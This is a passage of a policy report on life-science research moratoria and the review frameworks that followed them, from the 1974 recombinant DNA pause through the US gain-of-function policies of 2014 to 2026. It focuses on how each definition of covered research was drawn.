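# Research moratoria in the life sciences and the review frameworks that followed them

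## Research moratoria and standing review: terms and the episodes compared

A research moratorium is a temporary halt to a defined kind of research that lasts until stated conditions are met. Scientists can agree on one among themselves, or a government can impose one. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the first moratorium came in 1974, when a group of American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. Scientists and governments have since called for halts to work on influenza viruses, a wider group of respiratory viruses, and the editing of human embryos.

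A moratorium and a ban both stop experiments, but they end differently. People who call a moratorium should state what would allow the work to resume, such as a finished risk assessment or a new set of rules, whereas a ban stands until somebody repeals it. In practice, a moratorium can continue much like a ban if nobody works to meet its conditions.

A funding pause is a moratorium that withholds public money, so it binds only those who receive that money. A company that funds its own laboratory can lawfully continue the same experiment. *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of research on human pathogens in the United States takes place in the private sector.

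A standing review framework is a procedure, with no end date, for deciding project by project whether and how a kind of research may go ahead. It stops only the projects that fail review. Governments have usually introduced one as a moratorium ended, and they sometimes combine the forms. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) combines a funding ban, a standing review and a funding pause. It bars federal agencies from funding one category of work, allows them to fund a neighbouring category only after an independent panel has reviewed the project, and requires them to keep an earlier suspension in force until that panel and the agencies' own guidance exist.

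### The research in dispute

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different sources, often from species that would not exchange genes in nature. They commonly put the joined molecule into a bacterium, which copies the DNA as it multiplies. By 1974 laboratories had done this with frog and fruit fly DNA. Much of modern biotechnology depends on the technique.

Broadly, gain-of-function research is any research that gives an organism a new or enhanced property. In policy, the term refers more narrowly to work that makes certain pathogens more dangerous, for instance by helping them spread or by making the disease they cause worse. Virologists who do this work want to learn how an animal virus might come to threaten people, so that health agencies can watch for warning signs and prepare vaccines. Critics doubt that the work does much to achieve these aims, and fear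 that an altered virus could escape or that somebody could copy it.

The fear of copying belongs to an older debate about dual-use research, which is research that people could use for good or harm. The bioethicist Selgelid (2016) points out in *Gain-of-Function Research* that almost any research fits that description. Policymakers therefore work with a smaller category, dual-use research of concern (DURC), which covers legitimate life-science research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm. People who argued about dual use in the 2000s worried mostly about terrorists and weapons programmes. The gain-of-function debate added the risk of laboratory accidents, which Selgelid thinks may be easier to measure than the risk of deliberate misuse.

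Genome editing means making a targeted change to an organism's DNA. In somatic editing, doctors change cells in a patient's body, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Heritable human genome editing, also called clinical germline editing, changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so the child carries the change and can pass it on. The calls for a moratorium concern heritable editing. Regulators handle somatic editing as they do other experimental treatments and have approved a somatic therapy for sickle cell disease.

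### Five episodes

| Episode | Who called it | What prompted it | Lever | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg letter, July 1974 | Eleven scientists on a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences | The new ability to join DNA from unrelated organisms and copy it in bacteria | Professional agreement | The Asilomar conference of February 1975, then the NIH Guidelines, with local biosafety committees |
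| Influenza researchers' pause, January 2012 | 39 researchers, among them the leaders of the disputed studies | The outcry over H5N1 viruses that spread between ferrets | Professional agreement | Research resumed after about a year; the US health department began special review of H5N1 proposals |
| US funding pause, October 2014 | The White House | Accidents in federal laboratories, on top of the H5N1 dispute | Grant money | The P3CO framework of December 2017 |
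| US suspension, May 2025 | President Trump, in Executive Order 14292 | COVID-19 and US funding of research in China | Grant money, backed by penalties in the grant terms | The policy of July 2026, which bars funding for one category and sends another to review |
| Calls on germline editing, since 2015 | Groups of scientists, repeatedly | New editing tools and their use on human embryos in the laboratory | Professional agreement, beside national laws that differ | No shared halt and no shared review body |

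No legislature ordered any of the four pauses on DNA and pathogen work. An executive order has legal force inside the government, but even Trump's order applies to university laboratories through the terms of their grants. Statute matters most for germline editing, which many countries prohibit by law.

### 1974: a worry the researchers raised themselves

The scientists doing the experiments raised the alarm about recombinant DNA in 1974. Participants at a 1973 conference on nucleic acids had asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards of the new molecules. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered seven scientists at MIT, including James Watson and David Baltimore. The resulting letter, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July.

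The committee worried mainly about *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium that laboratories used to copy the joined DNA. Strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A new piece of DNA might therefore spread through people, animals or plants with unpredictable effects. The committee asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment, roughly those involving antibiotic resistance or toxins and those involving animal viruses. It asked them only to think carefully before doing a third type, which put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria.

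Berg and colleagues also proposed what should happen during the pause. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards, develop ways to contain them and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their concerns were based on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and accepted that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

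Many scientists protested the moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine, everyone observed it. That is a strong claim, since no inspectors enforced the request. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They were particularly concerned with whether to end the pause, according to the conference statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). The NIH Guidelines followed soon afterwards and have governed federally supported work ever since. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, NIH proposes replacing them with a draft policy that would cover all biohazards.

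### 2011–12: the ferret studies

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus. It had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from infected birds, but it did not pass from person to person. Two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, studied whether it could start to do so. Each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for people in influenza research. Fouchier called his "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

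The teams had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and in late 2011 US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The NSABB is a federal panel on life-science research that could be misused, and it had no legal power to block or change a paper. It recommended that the journals publish the findings without the details that could help someone misuse them. In March 2012, after reviewing revised manuscripts, it voted for full publication, unanimously on one paper and 12 to 6 on the other (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Scientists outside the board had also split, with some defending the original advice and others wanting the papers published in full.

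Between those two decisions, in January 2012, the lead authors and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended their work as safe and important but stopped because of the public argument, to give others time to consider the work, whereas Berg's committee had stopped because its own members were unsure. The pause lasted about a year. Before the signatories ended it, NIH held a workshop with influenza researchers from several countries on a draft procedure for funding such work.

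The controversy showed that the United States had no general policy on research that might create a pandemic pathogen. In February 2013 the health department issued its H5N1 procedure, which Epstein treats as the pattern for every later US policy on enhanced pathogens. Each has a trigger (wording that determines which projects need extra review), a list of principles that a project must satisfy, and a review by officials above the agency that wants to fund it.

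### 2014: accidents, and two statements

In the summer of 2014, several safety failures came to light in US government laboratories. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria in place of inactivated ones, vials of smallpox virus turned up that should have been gone for 35 years, and a culture of mild bird flu proved to contain H5N1. The accidents were evidence that containment could fail even in laboratories that should have had the country's most thoroughly developed safety procedures. They were poor evidence about gain-of-function research itself, because none involved an enhanced pathogen.

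On 14 July, eighteen scientists and scholars calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group (2014) asked researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of risks and benefits and a comparison with safer methods. The group wrote that accidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American academic and government laboratories. Most such accidents stay small, but one with a newly made, highly transmissible influenza strain might not. New strains that establish themselves in people have historically infected a quarter or more of the world's population within two years. The group proposed starting with a modern version of Asilomar.

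Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied two weeks later. Its members were confident that research on dangerous pathogens can be safe, and called it essential for understanding infectious disease. They thought the best protection was to run high-containment laboratories well rather than limit the types of experiment. They also cited Asilomar, but to support the opposite conclusion. They argued that recombinant DNA research had hardly any rules in 1975, whereas pathogen research already had regulations, peer review and safety committees. The statement had 36 signatures at launch, according to *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Paul Duprex, one of the statement's originators, told CIDRAP that the Cambridge statement was one factor in their decision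 to speak up.

The two groups disagreed most sharply about how well risks and benefits could be measured. The Cambridge group wanted the research to continue only after a numerical assessment. Scientists for Science replied that the results of such research are often unexpected and build up over years, so risks and benefits are hard to weigh accurately. The Congressional Research Service notes that no single repository collects laboratory incidents in the United States, so nobody can estimate the likelihood of an escape with much confidence. It also reports the counterargument that other fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data.

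The two camps were less clearly divided than their statements suggest. NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022) includes a comment by two signatories of the Cambridge statement, one of whom had also signed the rival statement. They saw important benefits in the research, worried about its safety, and had never supported a moratorium. The Cambridge statement's word "curtailed" could evidently be read in more than one way. Both groups wanted a meeting but differed over who should run it.

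On 17 October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The U.S. Government (2014) cited recent concerns about biosafety and biosecurity, and asked researchers who already had funding or got it from elsewhere to join the pause voluntarily. The NIH institute for infectious diseases sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects and contracts that it believed the pause covered. Officials expected to have a new policy in under a year, but the health department did not publish its P3CO framework, a procedure for reviewing proposals that involve enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, until December 2017.

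### 2025: a pause that replaced a framework

COVID-19 and an argument over an NIH-funded project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China prompted the next pause. Researchers there had combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, and NIH had decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the P3CO framework applied. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had paid for gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, firmly denied it. Epstein attributes the dispute to the two meanings of "gain-of-function". Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that required special review.

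Whether the pandemic began in a laboratory remains unsettled. Epstein finds no definitive evidence either way. In December 2024 the majority on a House subcommittee concluded that a research accident was the likely source, while the minority considered a natural origin still plausible.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). He accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight and of approving money for life-science research in China. He directed officials to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, and to suspend it at home at least until a new policy was ready. He also wrote that COVID-19 had "revealed the risk of such practices", a firmer claim than the evidence on the pandemic's origin supports.

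The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes how the 2025 order came one day before a new review policy was due to take effect, after universities had prepared for it. The policy, issued in 2024, covered both DURC and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. No general procedure had existed for the work stopped by the 2014 pause. The 2025 order also stopped work, and it required officials to revise or replace the new policy within 120 days. On 7 May NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy, stopped taking new applications for the affected research and told grant holders to look for such research in their own projects.

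The replacement policy came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and did not lift the suspension. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, said that projects already flagged would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. The replacement policy gave officials 90 days to create the review panel and 120 days to publish guidance.

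### Germline editing: calls without a common halt

Since 2015 scientists have repeatedly asked that nobody start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until there is better evidence of safety and broader public agreement. The first calls came as word spread that laboratories were trying the new editing tools on human embryos. Like the Berg letter, these calls rely on professional restraint, but they concern a clinical use, and many of the scientists who made them wanted laboratory research to continue. Despite the calls, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos in 2018.

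### What to ask of each pause

The episodes differ in science, politics and scale, but the people who ran or tried to run them faced the same practical problems. This section uses six questions to identify those problems.

- Who defined the covered research, and could a working scientist tell from the wording whether a given experiment fell inside it?
- Who sorted the projects: the investigator, the university or the funder? Each knows different things and has different reasons to answer yes or no.
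- Could a covered project continue by exception, and who had to agree?
- What ended the pause, and was it the condition that people had announced at the start?
- What does the review body that came afterwards examine, and can it refuse a project or only advise?
- Could anyone outside the laboratory have found out that a researcher had carried on regardless?

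## How the covered research was defined

In 1974 Paul Berg's committee described the experiments it wanted stopped. Later drafters named dangerous viruses, then described the kind of pathogen they feared, and in 2026 focused on the harm that research might do to society. Most of these changes brought in work that earlier wording had missed, and most also left researchers less sure whether their own projects were covered.

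### Scientists who drew the line themselves

Berg's committee asked for a halt to two types of experiment. Type 1 was building new plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria carry and copy) that might bring antibiotic resistance or toxin production to bacteria that lacked them. Type 2 was joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

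Both descriptions name materials and a procedure, so a molecular biologist could compare a planned experiment with them without predicting how dangerous the product would be. This suited the committee, which could not predict the danger either. The drawback was that harmless experiments stopped along with dangerous ones of the same type.

The committee's milder request was that work joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids "not be undertaken lightly", because many kinds of animal DNA contain sequences also found in certain tumour viruses. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes this passage and notes that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen also signed the letter. They had pioneered gene cloning in bacteria, so the restrictions applied to their own laboratories. *Trust in Science*, which compares the letter with later calls about genome editing, describes it as a temporary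 ban on Types 1 and 2, so other recombinant DNA work could continue.

The NIH Guidelines, which followed the moratorium, also define their reach by technique. They apply to NIH-supported institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid molecules (DNA and RNA). A laboratory that grows a dangerous natural bacterium without altering its genes therefore falls outside them. NIH (2026) compares this scope with the one in its draft replacement, which would cover research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves any of the following:

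- natural agents that cause human disease;
- genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, other than plants;
- toxins, prions and similar proteins;
- cells or organisms containing any of these.

The influenza researchers who paused their work in January 2012 wrote a much narrower definition. They stopped research with highly pathogenic H5N1 "leading to the generation of viruses that are more transmissible in mammals". They also promised not to experiment with live H5-type viruses that already spread between ferrets. The wording closely matched the disputed studies, and the researchers who had done them could hardly misread it. It left out work that might make H5N1 deadlier without helping it spread, as well as work on every other virus.

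### Officials start with lists

In March 2012 the US government issued a DURC policy for federally funded research. A project needed closer scrutiny if it used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and its funders could reasonably anticipate one of seven effects, such as greater transmissibility. Officials then asked whether it met the definition of DURC, which the NSABB had written in 2007. The list included H5N1, anthrax, Ebola virus and the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. It did not include any coronavirus or the tuberculosis bacterium.

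The ferret studies would have met both tests. Epstein nevertheless calls the policy both broader and shallower than the problem the NSABB had just debated. It covered many agents that had nothing to do with pandemics, yet applied the same standard to work that could start a pandemic as to work with far smaller consequences.

The health department's H5N1 framework of February 2013 covered proposals "reasonably anticipated to confer gain-of-function attributes" that would let influenza viruses carrying a particular H5N1 gene spread among mammals through respiratory droplets. Within weeks, Chinese authorities reported deaths from another bird influenza, H7N9, which the wording did not cover. The department extended the framework to H7N9 in August, but a rule that named specific viruses could not cover a new one until someone had identified it.

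White House officials drafted the funding pause of October 2014 to cover influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It applied to projects reasonably anticipated to produce a virus with "enhanced pathogenicity and/or transmissibility in mammals via the respiratory route". The following month, the U.S. Government said it had chosen these viruses because they could cause serious illness and spread easily through the respiratory route. The pause did not cover other pathogens, whatever researchers planned to do with them.

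Within the three groups, however, the pause reached a long way. It covered every influenza virus, including mild ones, and set no minimum level of danger for the result. Read literally, a project that turned a very mild strain into a slightly less mild one would count. Officials did rule out some work in advance:

- experiments with isolated genes that produced no virus capable of replicating;
- computer modelling;
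- tests of natural viruses, unless researchers could expect the tests themselves to make the viruses more transmissible or harmful.

### Describing the pathogen instead of naming it

In May 2016, the NSABB, whose members came from outside the government, proposed a definition that no longer named specific pathogens. It recommended extra review for "gain-of-function research of concern", meaning any study reasonably anticipated to generate a pathogen that was probably both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The pathogen had to be capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among people and likely to cause significant illness or death. Epstein calls this the first US definition in the field based on risk instead of a list. A project would qualify because of the pathogen it was expected to produce, whatever organism the researchers started with.

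In January 2017, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) kept the two properties but used the term "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", partly to avoid the confusion around "gain-of-function". The health department adopted the definition in its P3CO framework that December. The new term also caused a misunderstanding, because it sounds as if the starting organism must already be a potential pandemic pathogen. The definition covered work that began with any pathogen, including one that did not infect people, if the enhanced version could cause a pandemic.

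The board had expected vaccine production and disease surveillance to need review only rarely, but wanted review of any study that generated a pathogen with both properties. OSTP instead excluded pathogens modified in those activities from its definition of enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, even if they had both properties.

COVID-19 exposed another weakness in the 2017 definition, which was limited to highly virulent pathogens and might have left out an enhanced virus much like SARS-CoV-2. That virus was only modestly virulent by the definition's standards, but it spread very easily and did enormous damage. In March 2023 the NSABB recommended extending the definition to moderate transmissibility and virulence, and dropping the exemptions for vaccines and surveillance.

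In December 2022, Congress required OSTP's director to establish or update a policy for "enhanced pathogens of pandemic potential" but left the officials writing the policy to define that term. OSTP issued it in May 2024, replacing the two DURC policies and the P3CO guidance with a single policy covering two categories of research.

Category 1 descended from the DURC policies and kept their structure: covered agents, listed outcomes, and a judgment about whether misuse was a real concern. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that the drafters had replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories into which more might fall, and had paid attention to threats to crops and livestock as well as people. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs). A project belonged there if it met three conditions:

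- it involved a pathogen with pandemic potential, or would modify a pathogen so that it was reasonably anticipated to become one;
- researchers could reasonably anticipate greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, or the work would generate or use an extinct pathogen or an already identified PEPP;
- the result might pose a significant threat to public health, health systems or national security.

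OSTP wrote "significant threat" where the board had suggested "severe threat", which lowered the threshold for coverage. The rules were still narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* news story reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

The executive order of May 2025 replaced this wording. The order's definition, which the University of Maine passed on to researchers there, covered work on an infectious agent or toxin that involved "enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". In its *Implementation Update*, NIH told grant holders that the order's definitions now superseded the agency's version of the 2024 policy.

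### The seven outcomes of July 2026

OSTP approved the present definition on 20 July 2026. Dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research is work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes, and that could also have serious consequences for society. The U.S. Government lists these outcomes:

1. making the agent's harmful consequences worse;
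2. disrupting a beneficial immune response, or the effectiveness of immunization;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other interventions, or harder to detect;
4. increasing its stability, its transmissibility or the ease of disseminating it;
5. altering the hosts or tissues that it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

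These are nearly the same seven effects that officials listed in 2012, but the 2012 policy applied them to only 15 agents, while the 2026 policy applies them to almost any agent. The 2026 policy uses the definition of "biological agent" from a federal criminal statute. It covers any microorganism or infectious material, including bread mould, that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment. Because this definition excludes so little, the test of serious consequences is the main limit on which research is covered.

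Federal agencies may not fund research in this category. Potential DGOF research, which needs independent review before they can fund it, is work that "could potentially result" in one of the same outcomes and could have the same serious consequences.

### Five cases under each definition

Much depends on these differences, as five kinds of project show:

- a seasonal influenza strain altered to grow well for vaccine production;
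- a chimeric coronavirus, built from parts of different bat viruses to study whether such viruses could infect people;
- a study that makes tuberculosis bacteria resistant to a drug in clinical use;
- a reconstruction of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic;
- a computer design for a new pathogen that nobody builds.

Officials have ruled on few such cases, so most of the entries below rest on the plain wording.

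| Definition | Vaccine strain | Chimeric coronavirus | Drug-resistant tuberculosis | 1918 virus | Computer design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg letter, 1974 | Only if made by joining viral genes to a plasmid | Only if made by joining viral genes to a plasmid | Yes, if a new plasmid carries the resistance | Only if made by joining viral genes to a plasmid | No |
| Influenza researchers' pause, 2012 | No | No | No | No | No |
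| DURC policy, 2012 | No, agent not listed | No, agent not listed | No, agent not listed | Yes | No |
| H5N1 framework, 2013 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Only if likely to be more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Disputed; NIH decided that the Wuhan work was outside | No | Unclear, since rebuilding may not be enhancing | No, by express exclusion |
| NSABB proposal, 2016 | Rarely | Only if likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent | Probably not | Probably | No |
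| P3CO framework, 2017 | No, exempt | Only if likely to be highly transmissible and highly virulent | Probably not | Unclear, since rebuilding may not be enhancing | No |
| DURC/PEPP policy, 2024 | Rarely, but no exemption | Category 2 if a PEPP is likely | Not Category 2; Category 1 depends on its agents | Category 2 | Not Category 2 |
| DGOF policy, 2026 | Probably not, unless serious harm could follow | Review or bar, if serious harm could follow | Review or bar, if serious harm could follow | Barred, if serious harm could follow | No, unless an entity of concern takes part |

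The tuberculosis study's status changes the most. It was outside the 2012 policy because of the agent, and outside the pandemic definitions because tuberculosis spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics. The 2026 list includes drug resistance as an outcome, so whether agencies may fund the study now depends on how they judge the harm. A strain that resists a front-line drug is plainly worse for the patient who catches it, but it is much less clear that it could overwhelm a health system. This judgment matters in practice because about half of the 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025 involve tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news story.

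Nearly every definition left out computer design because the drafters were regulating work with physical pathogens. The 2026 policy makes this exclusion explicit and covers a project once it includes plans to create the designed agent. The exclusion protects a great deal of harmless modelling, but it also lets a researcher complete a dangerous design on a computer before any duty to seek review begins. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and artificial intelligence meet.

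### Lists, outcomes and consequences

Drafters can define the covered research by naming the agents, describing the result that the research is expected to have, or setting a level of harm. The definitions combine these methods in different proportions.

A list of organisms is the easiest method to apply, because researchers know which organism they are using and two universities reading the same list should reach the same answer. Epstein also points to a legal advantage. If the government made its definition of enhanced pathogens a binding regulation, courts might find a description of their properties too subjective to tell scientists what the law forbids. A list of names carries less of that risk. But a list leaves out pathogens that nobody has thought to add, as happened with H7N9 in 2013, and it can cover routine studies merely because they use a listed organism. The DURC policy reduced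 the second problem by covering a study only if it also involved a worrying effect.

Defining research by its expected outcome lets officials catch a dangerous product made from an unremarkable organism, but someone has to forecast the result. The definition also has to say how large a change matters, because "enhanced" alone covers tiny increases from a harmless starting point. The 2014 pause had this flaw. The 2016 and 2017 definitions avoided it by describing the finished pathogen, which made the forecast harder.

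Outcome definitions can have gaps too, and Epstein found two in Category 2 of the 2024 policy. It referred to modifying "any pathogen", so it did not cover a pandemic pathogen made from a microorganism that caused no disease. It also did not cover an entirely new pathogen, which would be neither a modification of an existing one nor a revival of an extinct one. Epstein thought it unlikely that anyone could make an entirely new pathogen soon, but proposed small wording changes to close both gaps.

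A definition based on possible consequences comes closest to what people fear. It can cover a crop disease or an unfamiliar organism without naming either, and it should exclude research that could do little damage. But it also requires the most speculation, because a microbiologist has to estimate how an organism would behave outside the laboratory and then how it would affect hospitals or export markets. Few microbiologists are trained to make the second estimate.

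Even a fairly precise definition can confuse the people who must apply it. Epstein cites a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, yet the health department had reviewed only four projects in seven years. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution, and they may have understood the category far too broadly. Otherwise, the department was missing most of the research its rule covered, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

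### The phrases that decide cases

US definitions used the phrase "reasonably anticipated" for more than a decade. Some researchers objected that nobody can know a pathogen's properties before making it, and that they would not need the experiment if they could. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to apply before they take place, so it must rely on anticipation, and that anticipation should be reasonable. This answers the claim that prediction makes no sense, but it does not help much when two competent virologists make different predictions.

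In 2024, OSTP tried to settle what "reasonably anticipated" means. An outcome qualifies if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it to occur "with a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible and highly unlikely does not count. The definition gives no number, though, and what counts as trivial depends on the stakes. Most scientists would consider a two per cent chance that an experiment will fail trivial, but few people would say the same of a two per cent chance of producing a pandemic virus.

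The 2026 policy keeps this definition almost word for word but attaches it to a different phrase, "has/have the potential", which appears in neither research category's definition. Potential DGOF research is work that "could potentially result in" an outcome, which readers will probably take to mean the same thing. DGOF research requires "a substantial risk", which must mean something more, or every project sent for review would already be barred. The policy does not define "substantial", so funding agencies have to use an undefined word to separate projects they may support after review from projects they may not support at all.

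The word "seeks" raises a different problem. Read literally, it makes a project DGOF research if the project aims for a listed outcome and could result in serious harm, even if it will probably fail. The tuberculosis study aims to produce the resistant strain, so its investigators could not avoid the category by arguing that they were unlikely to succeed.

The U.S. Government defines the remaining term, "significant negative societal consequences", as an event with substantially negative effects on one or more critical systems, which include public health, agriculture, the economy, national security and the environment. "Substantially" is no clearer than "significant", so the examples are more useful. They include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and a loss of trade in an important farm commodity. The policy also counts an information hazard, meaning knowledge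 that could itself enable harm. A plant virus that would never infect a person could therefore meet the definition, as could a published finding.

The definition is even less specific about the likelihood of the harm than about its size. It covers research that "could" have such consequences and sets no minimum probability. A footnote adds that some research will help to develop medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments, and that this benefit should be weighed against the possible harm. Because the footnote is attached to the definition itself, it is unclear whether a large enough benefit takes a project out of the prohibited category or only supports the case for a project that was never in it.

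### How mirror organisms entered the text

Proteins, DNA and many other molecules of life can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would be built entirely from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror organisms could probably evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and so cause widespread lethal infections. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, and the shapes of mirror organisms' molecules would be unfamiliar.

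The policy that OSTP had issued seven months earlier did not cover mirror organisms, because it applied to modified or revived pathogens and a mirror organism would be neither. Epstein pointed this out in June 2025 and proposed changing "eradicated or extinct" to "novel, eradicated, or extinct". The US National Academies also took up the subject that year.

OSTP solved the problem differently in July 2026. It added a footnote to the first of the seven outcomes, which concerns making an agent's harmful consequences worse. The footnote reads, "This includes creation of mirror organisms." OSTP did not explain in the text why it added the footnote or put it there. The placement is awkward because someone who builds a mirror organism from scratch is not making an existing agent worse. Epstein's word "novel" would have fitted more naturally and covered other new pathogens too.

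The short footnote also does not specify how much earlier-stage work it affects. Chemists can make individual mirror-image molecules, but that is a long way from creating an organism. The rule's reference to a "substantial risk of achieving" an outcome might cover the last steps towards a living mirror cell, but it does not define where those steps begin. 虎嗅网 reports that scientists disagree about the prohibition, which some consider premature, and that no government has yet banned the research by law. The American measure withholds federal money but does not legally ban the research.

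### The charge of vagueness

Complaints about the wording began well before the 2026 policy. After the executive order of May 2025, several experts called its language vague and so broad that it could curtail low-risk pathogen studies of great potential benefit, according to a *Science* report relayed by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of this research, cautiously supported the order.

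Lipsitch's criticism of the new text therefore carries particular weight. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes Lipsitch as saying that the policy's implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The wording allows both extremes, since a confident investigator can decide that serious consequences are unlikely and treat almost any project as outside the policy, while a cautious university lawyer can reason that nearly any pathogen "could" cause serious harm and send everything for review.

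Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that the policy was intended to chill all kinds of infectious-disease research. That motive is hard to prove, and officials deny it. Her stronger objection is practical: researchers cannot always predict their results, and under this policy a wrong prediction can lead to an institution losing its federal funding and up to five years of eligibility for new life-science money. Epstein defended judging research by its anticipated results under rules that sent a project to extra review, where misclassifying it mattered less.

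The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the categories were too broad. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society warns that shutting down the research they describe would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed efforts to hold other countries to American standards but would rather see money spent on safe facilities and training. Segal also found the instructions for weighing risks against benefits too general, according to 虎嗅网. The society's resistance is unsurprising because it represents many scientists whose grants are at stake, but that cannot explain Lipsitch's doubts about the wording.

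The U.S. Government, by contrast, says the policy turns "multiple, complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard". HHS, the health department, describes it as a risk-based approach that focuses on what research might cause instead of "a limited list of pathogens". NIH director Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls it a "paradigm shift" and the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, written for a federation of biology societies, describes the same change from lists to consequences.

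The argument against lists is sound, because nobody could have listed SARS-CoV-2 in 2018 and a researcher can make a dangerous pathogen from an unlisted one. But the government's account of the earlier rules is incomplete. It fits the DURC policies of 2012 and 2014 but not the P3CO framework, whose definition contained no list, or Category 2 of the 2024 policy. Officials had already been describing pandemic pathogens by their properties for more than eight years.

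The 2024 text also shows that the government had an alternative to both a list and the present wording. Category 2 depended on wide and uncontrollable spread in people and on moderate to severe disease. Experts can disagree about these properties of a pathogen, but microbiologists know how to study them. The 2026 drafters replaced them with effects on society, which extended the definition to crop diseases, information hazards and organisms that nobody has made. They could have kept the older description for human pathogens and written a separate test for the additions.

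Agencies may still make the definition somewhat more precise. The policy requires each funder to publish guidance on how to apply it, and the Executive Office of the President must clear every plan. Central clearance should at least stop NIH and the agriculture department from reading "substantial risk" in different ways. Useful guidance would work through cases such as the tuberculosis study and show whether the policy covers each one.

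## Who decided whether a project was covered

For the 2014 funding pause, staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the NIH institute that funded most of this research, first identified 18 projects that might fall under these definitions and wrote to the investigators. In November, the U.S. Government explained that investigators were to assess for themselves whether the pause applied. NIH then discussed the experiments, and any results so far, with each investigator. If the answer was still unclear, the funding agency decided.

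Officials stopped covered work that NIH funded through contracts, but only asked researchers with existing NIH grants to pause such work voluntarily.

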